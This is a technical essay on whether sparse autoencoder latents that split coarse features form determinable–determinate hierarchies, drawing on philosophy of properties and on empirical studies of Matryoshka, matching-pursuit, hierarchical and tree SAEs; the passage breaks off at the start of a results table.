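Scarlet is a way of being red, but it doesn't follow that a scarlet latent's activity is a way for a red latent to be active. That inference treats the latents as if they were the colours they represent. Before checking whether fine features meet the criteria for being determinates of coarse ones, we have to decide whether we are comparing the latents or the properties they represent.

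### Properties, states and latents

We could compare properties of inputs, such as being a text about dogs and being a text about labradors, whose relation doesn't depend on any network. We could also compare states of the network, such as having an activation vector with a large component in some direction. Or we could compare the activity of latents, which depends on the weights of a particular SAE. A small SAE and a large one can take the same activation vector as input, so we can ask whether a latent being active in one implies that a latent is active in the other.

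One property can be a determinate of another even when the matching features of a text are not related that way. Being lithium is a good example of a determinate of being a chemical element, since an atom belongs to exactly one element and atomic number orders the elements. But "mentions lithium" is not a determinate of "mentions an element" in the same way, because a text can mention both lithium and sodium. We also can't infer from chemistry whether a network's state for lithium includes its state for "element", or whether an element latent activates on the word "lithium", which it would not do in an SAE with feature absorption.

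In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang and colleagues make these levels comparable by treating both human concepts and latents as sets of inputs. We can then check whether one set lies inside another. But this treats concepts with the same instances as the same concept, so if every dog in the data were a labrador, "dog" and "labrador" would be identical. Inclusion also has the weakness that Yablo granted in his minimal condition. The set of red and round things lies inside the set of red things, just as the set of scarlet things does, but red-and-round is not a determinate of red. So a failure of inclusion counts against determination, but inclusion does not establish it.

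The activation of a single latent is a clear case of determination. Being active is a determinable, and being active at a strength of exactly 0.8 is a determinate of it. An active latent must have exactly one strength, and the possible strengths are ordered. These marks of determination are harder to find in splitting, which is a relation between different latents.

### Does the fine latent imply the coarse one?

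Yablo's minimal condition for scarlet to be a determinate of red is that everything scarlet is necessarily red. In an SAE that only sets negative values to zero (a ReLU SAE), a latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary in activation space. One such region can lie wholly inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. So a broad latent is active on every possible activation vector that activates a narrow one only if their encoders point in the same direction and the narrow one has a higher threshold. They would then be related like "heavier than two kilograms" and "heavier than one kilogram".

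The network may never produce that vector, so the implication could still hold on real inputs. Zhang and colleagues looked for the implication in the first-letter task, using 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and about 169,000 tokens made of English letters. For each letter, they called the best-matching latents parents, and called any other latent a child if at least half of the tokens that activated it started with that letter. They measured how often a parent was active when a child was.

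| SAE | L0 | How often a parent is active when a child is | Share of the main parent's tokens that start with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, about 4,000 latents | 40 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| TopK, about 65,000 latents | 40 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| TopK, about 65,000 latents | 160 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| TopK, about 65,000 latents | 640 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, about 65,000 latents | 187 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The figure of 0.99 is weak evidence of entailment, because the parent has become so broad that almost anything implies it. On average, it was active on at least half of the tokens of nearly nine letters. The setting with an L0 of 160 is the most favourable, since the parent is still fairly specific there and is inactive only about one time in eleven when a child is active. But this implication depends on a setting that the researcher chooses, whereas anything scarlet is red however we measure it.

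In TopK SAEs, an inactive parent may still have detected the letter. When only *k* = 20 latents could be active, the parent's weighted sum was above zero on 85% to 96% of the tokens where a child was active without it, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The parent was off because other latents had larger sums, and it was usually well below the cutoff. With *k* at 80 or more, its typical rank was between 500 and 2,900. The entailment therefore holds better for what the encoder detects than for which latents are active.

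Zhang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs preserve hierarchies that people already recognise. They collected 1,628 concepts that form 1,614 nested pairs, such as words starting with "st" within words starting with S, and weekdays within expressions of time. In each SAE, they represented a concept by the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Of the 58,104 pairs across all the SAEs, only 0.8% were still nested. In 39% of pairs both concepts had the same latent, in 30% the broader concept had no suitable latent, and in 29% neither latent's set of active tokens lay inside the other's.

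Noise alone doesn't explain the last group. When the researchers replaced the narrower concept with a random subset of the broader one, pairs of letters and prefixes failed to nest 1.4% of the time, against 27% for real prefixes. Real prefixes fail more often because a letter latent means something like "this letter is near the start". The latent for B is also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Words beginning with "tw" therefore fall under the latent for W as well as the one for T, and in one SAE the W latent was the more selective of the two. A shade of red, by contrast, doesn't also fall under blue. The test used isolated words and a cut-off chosen by hand, so the 0.8% shouldn't be read as a general rate, but semantic pairs such as weekdays and time did little better, with only 12% nested.

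Starting from the latents gives a more hopeful result. For each latent, the researchers found the smallest other latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, and had a language model write a rule for each of the two. A pair passed if the broad rule accepted the narrow latent's tokens and the narrow rule rejected the broad latent's other tokens. When the broad latent was active on fewer than 1% of tokens, 70% of 40 pairs passed. When it was active on more than 10%, only 3% passed. Of the narrower latents, 87% were paired with a broad latent this common.

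Even the pairs that passed may not be determinates. In one example, latents for Reuters and CNN fall under a latent for news media. Reuters is a member of the class of news organisations, and Johnson contrasted class membership with determination. Inclusion can also arise without any hierarchy. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, the latents for inner clusters covered 92% to 95% of the clusters further out, while the latents for those outer clusters covered 70% to 73% of the inner ones. This is probably because a region with one flat boundary that contains an inner cluster also contains most of what lies beyond it.

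### Do sibling latents exclude each other?

Nothing can be scarlet and crimson all over, so latents that divide a coarse feature into determinates should not be active on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied which latents activate together in seven SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 49,152 latents each, and in several SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They compared how often each pair was active on the same token with the rate expected if the two were independent, which is the product of their separate frequencies.

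Co-occurrence fell every time the dictionary grew. Many pairs of latents occurred together less often than they would if they were independent. Some occurred together more often, but these pairs became less common in larger dictionaries. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that finer latents act more independently.

Some of the fall in co-occurrence would happen whatever the latents represent. If 30 latents are active on a token, they form 435 pairs. A dictionary of 1,536 latents contains about 1.2 million pairs, so an average pair occurs together on one token in 2,700. With 49,152 latents, the figure is one in 2.8 million. Independence is also the wrong standard for siblings, because features such as scarlet and crimson should occur together much less often than their frequencies predict. Independent features such as blue and square still occur together whenever a blue thing happens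 to be square. An average over all pairs can't show whether siblings co-occur less than predicted, because nearly all pairs are unrelated.

Clarke and colleagues' case studies are more informative. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is:

$$J(i, j) = \frac{|N_i \cap N_j|}{|N_i \cup N_j|}$$

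Here *N*ᵢ is the set of tokens that activate latent *i*. Two latents that never activate on the same token score 0. The researchers linked latents with high scores and removed the weaker links until no cluster had more than 200 members.

One cluster of latents in Gemma 2 2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central latent is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of", so this flat dictionary contains a small hierarchy. But the more specific latents don't exclude each other as shades of a colour do. "Many of" activates the "some of" latent more strongly than the "all of" latent, and "almost all of" does the opposite. A particular amount therefore corresponds to a mixture of latents. If anything here is a determinate, it is the whole pattern of activity, which a researcher won't find by examining one latent at a time.

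Again, how much these latents overlap depends on L0. In an SAE of the same width with an L0 of 22 instead of about 80, the categories in a similar cluster were much more distinct. Clarke and colleagues also found that clusters became smaller as dictionaries grew, which fits the idea that a large dictionary gives common mixtures their own latents.

Zhang and colleagues give a rough count of the latents that come from splitting. They took the tokens covered by a letter's latents in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents, then looked in a dictionary of about 65,000 for fragments, meaning latents with at least half of their tokens in that set. In the TopK SAEs with an L0 of 40, a typical letter had 579 fragments, and an average of 1.9 were active on each token that had any. If the fragments were exclusive siblings, the average would be 1. But Searle proposed that any two determinates of the same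 determinable must either exclude each other or be related as general to specific, so fragments for "st" and "str", for example, could be active together. The average can't distinguish such nested pairs from siblings that overlap without nesting.

Another mark of determination is that whatever has a determinable must have some determinate of it, and the same measurement tests this. The fragments covered only 75% of the coarse region, so on a quarter of its tokens the coarse latents were active but no fragment was. Some of these tokens may activate fine latents that straddle the region's edge and fail the one-half test. In the ReLU SAE, coverage was 60%. At an L0 of 640, it reached 97%, but about 39,400 latents then counted as fragments and over 500 were active on each token, so the high coverage is very weak evidence of determination.

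### What remains when the coarse feature is taken away?

A determinate is not its determinable plus an independent property. We can't test for this by checking whether the fine latent's decoder direction consists of the coarse one and something extra, as the calculation for the absorbed labrador shows. Let *p* and *c* be unit vectors for "dog" and for what is special to labradors, and let *b* and *s* be unit vectors for "blue" and "square", with *p* orthogonal to *c* and *b* orthogonal to *s*.

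| | Blue square | Absorbed labrador |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the fine latent | (*b* + *s*)/√2 | (*p* + *c*)/√2 |
| Cosine similarity with the coarse direction | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Coarse feature without the remainder | Blue circle | Poodle |
| Remainder without the coarse feature | Red square | Does not occur |

The first two rows are the same for both latents. The latents differ in the last row, which concerns the inputs. Squares can be red, but every labrador is a dog. Measuring the angle between the two directions cannot establish this.

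Other angles are no more helpful. If the remainder is ρ times as long as the coarse component, the similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2}}$$

The "short" latent has a similarity of 0.12 to the S probe, so the remainder is about eight times as long as the S component. Little of the latent's direction therefore concerns the first letter, but this doesn't show whether the remainder is a separate property. A latent that only combines three independent features of equal strength, such as blue, woollen and square, has a similarity of 0.58 to each, so it would count as new information under the threshold of 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2.

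Among properties of words, being the word "short" is a conjunction of starting with S and having "hort" after the first letter. The second property is independent of the first, because the letters that follow an S can also follow another letter, as "tone" does in "stone" and "atone".

A theory of how language models represent hierarchies seems to make every fine feature a conjunction. Park, Choe and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), propose that a model reaches a narrower concept from a broader one by adding an offset at right angles to it. For birds and animals, the condition is

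$$(v_{bird} - v_{animal}) \cdot v_{animal} = 0$$

According to *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), they showed that the unembedding layer, which turns a model's final activations into scores for the next token, encodes hierarchical relations geometrically. Their method covers only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it can't handle a pair such as Babe Ruth and baseball player. (That pair is again a member and its class.)

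"Animal plus an offset" resembles the traditional definition by genus plus differentia, but a perpendicular remainder proves nothing, because we can split any vector into a part along a given direction and a part perpendicular to it. The equation also implies that birds have exactly as much of the animal direction as animals in general do, which matches the idea that a determinate has its determinable in full. But the blue square also meets this condition, because (*b* + *s*) − *b* is *s*, which is perpendicular to *b*. Since the condition holds for both a determinate and a conjunction, it cannot be used to tell them apart.

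Johnson faced a version of this problem. He denied that determinates share their determinable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* traces this to the assumption that removing a part always leaves another part. If red were a part of scarlet, removing it would then leave some other, independent property, and scarlet would be a conjunction. To avoid this, we can deny either that removing a part always leaves another or that what determinates share is a part of them.

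The first way out is hard to apply to network states because these are directions. Subtracting a component from a vector always leaves another vector, so a researcher can add the labrador remainder *c* to the activations for a text about the weather. The network's labrador state can therefore be separated by intervention into a dog state and a remainder, even though "labrador", as a property of texts, can't be separated into "dog" and something independent. The philosopher Jessica Wilson's account of determination suggests how to interpret such an experiment, since it requires that the causal powers a determinate has beyond those of its determinable don't by themselves belong to any property. If adding *c* alone made the model write about retrievers' coats, for example, the remainder would look like a property of its own. If the model produced nothing coherent, the labrador state would be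 closer to a determinate of the dog state.

The geometry may also have a simpler origin than a model's representation of kinds. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studied word2vec, an older method that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. For branches of the WordNet database, the main directions of variation separated the words first into broad groups and then into finer ones. Large language models showed the same pattern. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. If co-occurrence is enough to produce this geometry, words that merely appear in similar contexts might be arranged like kinds and subkinds.

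A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that when one latent's inputs are subtracted from another's, the remainder is often not a property of its own. They took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as chance. For 31% of pairs, a language model could write an accurate rule for the tokens that activated both. Rules for the tokens that activated only one of the two did no better than chance. For example, a latent for the names of ancient peoples and places overlapped with one for words meaning outdated, and the overlap contained words about ancient times. These were overlapping latents, not coarse and fine ones, so the result doesn't show that splitting yields determinates.

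### Do the fine features vary along the same dimension?

Eric Funkhouser's 2006 model of determination explains what goes wrong with conjunctions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, each determinable has determination dimensions, the respects in which things that have it can differ from one another as things of that sort. For colours, these are hue, saturation and brightness. The dimensions define a space, in which a fully specific shade is a point and a less specific colour is a region. Property *B* then determines property *A* if three conditions hold:

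1. *A* and *B* have the same determination dimensions.
2. *B* has all the fixed requirements of *A*, as every kind of triangle must have three sides.
3. The region for *B* is a proper part of the region for *A*.

Scarlet is a determinate of red because its region lies inside red's in the same three-dimensional colour space. Red-and-round is not a determinate of red, because shape adds new dimensions. Similarly, a scarlet latent narrows the range of colours that red covers, while a blue-square latent adds the dimensions of shape to blue.

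By this standard, latents that tile a continuous feature are the best candidates. If an SAE divides a circle of hues into arcs, each arc is a smaller region of the same dimension. The "of" cluster in Gemma comes close, because its latents cover a scale from one to all. Clarke and colleagues found another candidate in a GPT-2 Small dictionary of about 24,500 latents. Five of the latents are active on the character strings at the end of social media links, and together they track how far a character is from the beginning of the string. Position is an ordered dimension, and one character can't be both second and fifth. The evidence for this dimension is the latents' combined activity, since no single latent labels a position.

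Tokens with different capitalisation are also a fairly good case. The latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L" divide instances of one letter by form, which is one way those instances differ. "Short" is a poor case. Words that start with S all do so in the same way, so meaning and the remaining letters are additional dimensions. The base64 latents are a mixed case, because the latent for encoded text adds a dimension to the one separating letters from digits.

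One objection to using Funkhouser's test here is that it depends on how we describe the coarse property. Suppose the determinable is a word's spelling, with one dimension for each letter. "Starts with S" is then a region in which the first letter is fixed and the others are free, and "short" is a point inside that region, so all three conditions hold. The same move makes red-and-round a determinate of red if we start from a space of visible appearance that includes both colour and shape. Funkhouser would answer that the dimensions must be those in which S-words differ with regard to starting with S, but this relies on our sense of what the property is. We have some idea of that for a label such as "dog", but not for a latent without a clear label, where the choice of dimensions would need support from how the network's activations vary.

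The philosopher Ingvar Johansson offers a criterion that depends less on description. He claims that two determinates of the same determinable can always be continuously connected, as red shades into orange and then yellow, whereas no series of intermediate colours leads to a shape. We can look for such connections in activations. There are phrases between "some of" and "all of" with intermediate patterns of activity, but presumably nothing comparable between Reuters and CNN. Dorrell's conditions allow a dictionary of mutually exclusive latents at right angles to one another. Such latents are all equally dissimilar, so their directions can't be ordered by similarity as shades of red can.

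Johansson holds that only the most general determinables, such as colour, exist in their own right, and that intermediate ones, such as red, are divisions that people make. When latents tile a circle, the arcs they cover are similar divisions, made by the SAE. So the latents that behave most like determinates are also those whose boundaries are least informative about the network.

### Subsets, disjunctions, species and parts

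Since few latents pass every test, other relations between the general and the specific may describe them better.

| Relation | What it requires | Example among latents |
|---|---|---|
| Determinable and determinate | A narrower range on the same dimensions | Arcs of a circle of hues |
| Conjunct and conjunction | Independent properties that occur together | Blue square, "the" in topology |
| Set and subset | Every case of one is a case of the other | "Short" among words that start with S |
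| Disjunction and disjunct | Any one of several conditions | A broad latent that covers several features in a small dictionary |
| Genus and species | A kind, and what marks off one of its subkinds | Labradors among dogs |
| Class and member | An individual that belongs to a class | Reuters among news organisations, Einstein among scientists |
| Whole and part | One direction is a component of another | The S direction inside the "short" latent's direction |

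The safest description is that a fine feature covers a subset of what the coarse one covers, but it is also the least informative, since scarlet things, red round things and a random half of all red things are all subsets of the red things. It is also wrong more often than the labels suggest. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 latents that took over a letter from its parent latents in at least three cases, and 99.99% of them covered neither a subset nor a superset of the parent's tokens. About half of their tokens didn't start with the letter. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, one of these latents covers 306 of the S-words that the main S latent misses. It responds to "st" anywhere, including in "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens begin with S, so its category overlaps the S latent's instead of being a special case of it.

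Zhang and colleagues define splitting as a coarse set being roughly the union of several fine sets with little overlap, which is most naturally read as making the coarse feature a disjunction of the fine ones. Under this definition alone, any way of dividing a set counts as splitting, so a latent for "Albert Einstein or the phrase 'make sure'" would split into two finer latents. To rule out arbitrary groupings, disjunctive accounts of red, such as Lenny Clapp's, require the shades to resemble one another. Adding that requirement to splitting makes the result depend on how resemblance is measured, and decoder similarity has grouped variable stars with galaxies because of their acronyms.

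The disjunctive view also makes a coarse feature depend on a complete list of fine ones. Gideon Rosen objects that someone can fully understand the word "blue" without having any idea of cerulean. Similarly, a small SAE can have a latent for red and none for its shades. It is harder to recover "red" from a large dictionary alone, because one must find every latent that covers some red things, including those labelled as something else. The fragments that Zhang and colleagues collected covered only 60% to 75% of the coarse region at moderate L0.

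Genus and species fits dogs and labradors better than the colour analogy does. Breeds differ in ancestry as well as in size and coat, and we wouldn't call being a labrador a precise value of being a dog. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz noticed a weakness in definitions by genus and differentia. If a human being is a rational animal, nothing in the definition makes "animal" the genus and "rational" the differentia, so we could equally well reverse them. The same ambiguity affects the blue square, which is both a kind of blue thing and a kind of square, and the prefix "tw", which falls under both T and W. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest arranging latents in a lattice instead of a tree, so that an item can have several broader ones that aren't themselves nested.

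The part-whole relation fits decoder directions, such as that of the "short" latent with its S component, better than it fits properties. Sara Worley proposed that a determinable's constituents are a subset of its determinates' constituents, so an equilateral triangle has everything a triangle has and more. Her account seems to turn every determinate into a conjunction, which is also the difficulty with the parent-plus-offset picture.

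How to interpret an experiment depends on the choice. Suppose ablating a fine latent changes what the model does. If it is a blue-square latent, the change might be due to only one of the two properties, and the researcher can find out which by testing red squares and blue circles. If it is a scarlet latent, red is not a separate property that might have had no effect, and the useful comparison is with crimson. If the coarse latent is a loose disjunction, a result for one of its cases gives no reason to expect the same of the others. And if the fine latent's direction contains the coarse one as a part, the result is as ambiguous as it was for the scarlet latent that had absorbed red.

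## Can one dictionary hold coarse and fine features together?

If a dictionary kept both the red latent and the scarlet latent active on a scarlet target, a researcher could subtract each in turn and compare the effects. Under Dorrell's condition, the best possible flat dictionary can't keep both active, so researchers who want both levels have had to change the loss, the encoder or both.

### Reconstructing from the first latents alone

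A Matryoshka SAE changes only the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and decoder but put the latents in a fixed order with several cut-off points. The latents before a cut-off form a prefix, and each prefix must reconstruct the activations by itself. If *M* is the set of prefix sizes, the last of which is the whole dictionary, the loss is

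$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| x - \Big(b^{dec} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big) \Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{aux}(x)$$

The last term is the usual one for reviving dead latents. The encoder runs only once, so every reconstruction uses the same activations. In the main experiments, BatchTopK keeps these activations sparse. With a single prefix, the formula is the loss of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

To see what the extra terms do, suppose the first prefix contains only the dog latent and the second contains both the dog and labrador latents. A labrador's activation vector is *p* + *c*, where *p* represents "dog" and *c* represents what is specific to labradors.

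| On a labrador | Faithful latents | Absorbing latents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy made by the dog latent alone | *p* | 0 |
| Squared error of that copy | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error with both latents | 0 | 0 |
| Total activation | 2 | 1.41 |

Absorption still reduces the total activation on each labrador by 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the squared error. At 0.1 per unit of activation, the sparsity penalty falls by only 0.06. In a BatchTopK SAE, absorption frees a slot for another latent, which would have to lower the total error by more than 1 to offset the added error.

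The faithful arrangement also makes ablation easier to interpret. Subtracting the labrador latent's contribution removes only *c*, and subtracting the dog latent's removes only *p*. If a network responds to any dog, ablating the dog latent should therefore change its response, but ablating the labrador latent should not.

This protection depends on a cut-off falling between the two latents. If they are in the same group, every term of the loss includes both or neither, and absorption lowers the loss as much as it does in a flat SAE. The first prefix is also a small dictionary, so hedging can return there. With the frequencies from the earlier hedging example, the sum of the two reconstruction terms is smallest when the dog latent tilts about 7 degrees towards "labrador", compared with 13 degrees in an SAE that has only that latent.

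### From a toy tree to Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with a known hierarchy. Each feature had its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and a child feature could be present only when its parent was. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latent was off whenever one of its children was on, and the directions of parents and children overlapped heavily. The Matryoshka SAE kept the parent latent on whenever a child was on, and its latents matched the true features almost one to one. These conditions were favourable, since both SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the researchers tuned the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity to match the true average number of active features.

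They then looked at a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained ordinary SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 latents and followed individual latents from one size to the next. At 300 latents, one latent responds to female words, including "she", "her", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". At 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responds to "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now has its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity has a latent for female words in general, another for female names without such gaps, and others for Lily and Sue. They identified these families using a similarity score with a cut-off of 0.6. Where a fine latent had several possible parents, their diagram showed only the most similar one.

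In their main test, Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 values from 20 to 320, and compared them with six other designs. Each Matryoshka SAE had 65,536 latents, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and was trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

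The Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, against 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activations back into Gemma, its next-token predictions were about as good with either design at the larger L0 values. Labels written by a language model also predicted the latents' activity about equally well for both designs.

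Matryoshka SAEs also beat every other design on two tests of how well their latents isolate a concept. In the first, the researchers trained a classifier on data in which a profession such as nursing always went with being female, then ablated the gender latents and checked whether the classifier could still identify the profession. In the second, they ablated the latents for one class of text and checked whether classifiers for other classes were unaffected. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka scores held steady or improved on almost every measure, while those of other designs often fell.

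The results are less favourable on small models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers can list many of the true features in advance because they know the board position. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the board about as well as other designs when L0 was below 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues note that an L0 above 150 is a large fraction of the model's 512 dimensions. Facts about single squares may also have too little hierarchy for nesting to help. Still, this is the only comparison on a trained network with a list of correct answers, and it shows no advantage for nesting.

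### Is a prefix as good as a separate dictionary?

If each prefix were as good as an SAE trained at that size, a single Matryoshka SAE could replace a series of dictionaries. To check, Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 36,864 latents and five prefixes, and compared each prefix with a separate BatchTopK SAE of the same size and sparsity. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance at every size. They also degraded Gemma's predictions less, though this gap narrowed as the prefixes grew.

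| Prefix size | Average number of active latents in the prefix |
|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

On an average token, 22 of the 32 active latents come from the first 6% of the dictionary, and only three come from the last half. A prefix is a compromise because its latents must reconstruct the activations alone and also work alongside thousands of later latents, while a separately trained SAE only has to reconstruct them alone. For the best possible description with 2,304 latents, training an SAE of that size is still the better choice.

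### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. Their matching-pursuit SAE uses an older signal-processing algorithm that picks latents in sequence instead of computing all the activations at once. It starts with a residual *r* equal to the activation vector *x* (leaving the constant *b* aside), and at each step it finds the latent whose direction best matches the residual and subtracts that latent's contribution:

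$$j = \arg\max_i \; d_i \cdot r, \qquad a = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r' = r - a\, d_j$$

Because each direction has length one, two facts follow:

$$d_j \cdot r' = 0, \qquad \|r'\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - a^2$$

The new residual is at right angles to the latent just chosen, so the next step fits only what that latent left unexplained. The error never rises from one step to the next. A researcher can therefore take more or fewer steps without retraining, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse when the number of active latents differs from the number used in training.

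Costa and colleagues designed the matching-pursuit SAE for the hierarchies that Park and colleagues describe, in which directions at different levels must be at right angles but siblings may overlap. Costa and colleagues call this arrangement conditional orthogonality. They tested several SAEs, including a Matryoshka SAE, on artificial data from a small tree, varying the similarity between siblings. Only the matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the similarity within levels and the separation between them.

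But the algorithm does not prevent absorption by itself. Suppose a labrador has the activation vector *p* + 0.5*c*. If the dictionary has latents for *p* ("dog") and *c* ("labrador"), the encoder selects "dog" first, because its inner product is 1 against 0.5, and then adds "labrador". But if the dictionary also has a latent along *p* + 0.5*c*, its inner product is 1.12, so the encoder selects it first. That leaves a residual of zero, so the dog latent is not selected. The rule about right angles applies to successive choices on one input and does not directly limit which blends the dictionary contains.

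This may be why the design did poorly on a language model. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction, but more absorption and splitting than an ordinary TopK SAE. Its latents also had more similar directions and were harder to interpret.

### Giving each coarse latent its own small dictionary

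Neither of these designs records which fine latent belongs to which coarse one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, write the relation into the network. Their hierarchical SAE (H-SAE) has a top-level dictionary, and each top-level latent comes with a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 sublatents. The small SAE runs only if its parent is active. It works in a subspace of a few dimensions and keeps only its strongest sublatent:

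$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(V_j x) \Big)$$

Here *z*ⱼ is the parent's activation and *d*ⱼ its direction. The matrix *V*ⱼ maps the activations into the parent's subspace, and *U*ⱼ maps the result back. The loss adds a tenth of the error from the top level alone, so that parents must be meaningful themselves and not just switch on their small SAEs. This is the Matryoshka idea with a much lower weight. Since only the *k* active parents run their small SAEs, the extra sublatents add little computing time.

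Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in several languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs, and replacing the activations with these reconstructions harmed Gemma's predictions less. In one example, a parent latent for marriage has sublatents for marriage, engagement and divorce. The parent also responds to "Shaadi", the Hindi word for marriage.

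This family looks more like a topic and its parts than a colour and its shades, though, because divorce is not a way of being married. The architecture also guarantees two of the marks of determination, since a sublatent can be active only with its parent and never with another sublatent of the same parent. Even sublatents assigned to parents at random would behave this way, so finding these marks in an H-SAE is no evidence that the network has them. Allowing only one active sublatent per parent can also misrepresent the text. If a sentence concerns both lithium and sodium, an "element" latent can activate a sublatent for only one of them.

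### When the fine latent is not a special case

Researchers usually identify families in a dictionary by what Cao and colleagues call activation coverage, counting one latent as the parent of another if it is active on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. Cao and colleagues show two ways this goes wrong. One latent in their SAEs is active on about 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning, yet it covers most of the rarer latents perfectly. Another, for words about time such as "today" and "morning", covers a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", but only because it is weakly active on the party names.

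They therefore add a reconstruction condition. To estimate the true direction *d\** of the child's concept, they train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child is active. The pair's score is the smaller of two similarities:

$$S_{res} = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_{child},\; d^* \cdot d_{parent}\big)$$

Both latents must help build the child's concept, which rules out the time latent as a parent of "Republican". The condition isn't sufficient either. A latent for numerical prefixes, active on "Mon" and "Poly", has a direction that matches the probe for "Monday" better than the time latent's does, although Monday is not a kind of prefix. Activation coverage rules out this case.

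Their Tree SAE has two or four layers. Each latent has one parent in an earlier layer, or none, and can be active only if its parent is. Unlike an H-SAE, it allows several children of one parent to be active at once. The loss is a sum of reconstruction errors, each using the layers up to some depth, as in a Matryoshka SAE. To show why this helps, Cao and colleagues work out the loss for one parent and one child on an input that contains the child's concept. Let *S*ₚ and *S*꜀ be the similarities of the parent's and the child's directions to *d\**. If the two directions are nearly at right angles and the activations take their best values, the losses are approximately

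$$\text{flat: } 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

If the child represents the concept fully, a parent unrelated to the concept adds nothing to the flat loss. The same arrangement leaves an error of 1 under the nested loss, because the parent must also reconstruct the input without the child. But the nested loss is lowest at *S*ₚ = 1, where the parent represents the child's concept itself. Presumably the parent's other children prevent this, though the calculation does not include them.

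In SAEs with about 24,600 latents, the Tree SAE roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption, splitting and interpretability, and it reconstructed the activations better. In the main comparison, Cao and colleagues checked whether both directions in each parent–child pair were among the five that best matched the probe for the child. Far more pairs passed in the Tree SAE than in the other designs, whether the pairs came from the built-in tree or from activation coverage. The test is close to the condition the Tree SAE was designed to satisfy, so the result is stronger evidence that the design works than that GPT-2 organises concepts this way. Some pairs in the tree still violated the condition, and the rigid structure left many latents dead. The tree would also force a latent for words beginning with "tw" under either T or W, although it belongs under both.

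### What a meaningful hierarchy requires

Each of these designs came with its own tests. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) drew on SAE research and older work on taxonomies to compile a common list of tests in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* Their running example is "tennis" as the parent of "tennis racket".

| Requirement | What should hold | How they measure it |
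|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent has a coherent meaning | Similarity among the images that activate it |
| Abstractness | The parent is more general than the child | The parent's images are less alike than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent belong together | Similarity between the children's strongest images |
| Implication | An active child comes with an active parent | Share of the child's images that activate the parent |
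| Dominance | The parent is at least as strongly active as the child | Share of images where this holds when both are active |
| Refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's images that activate some child |
| Correlation | Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation where some child is active |

The list is looser than the marks of determination. Under it, a racket can be a child of tennis, although a racket is not a way of being tennis, and a parent can be active when none of its children are.

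Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents and 64 of them active per input. The activations came from three networks: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learned from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Only the H-SAE specifies which latents are parents, so the researchers linked two latents if one was active on at least 90% of the other's inputs, weighted by activation strength. These are the results on CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

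| SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Levels | Latents at level 3 or deeper | Variance unexplained |
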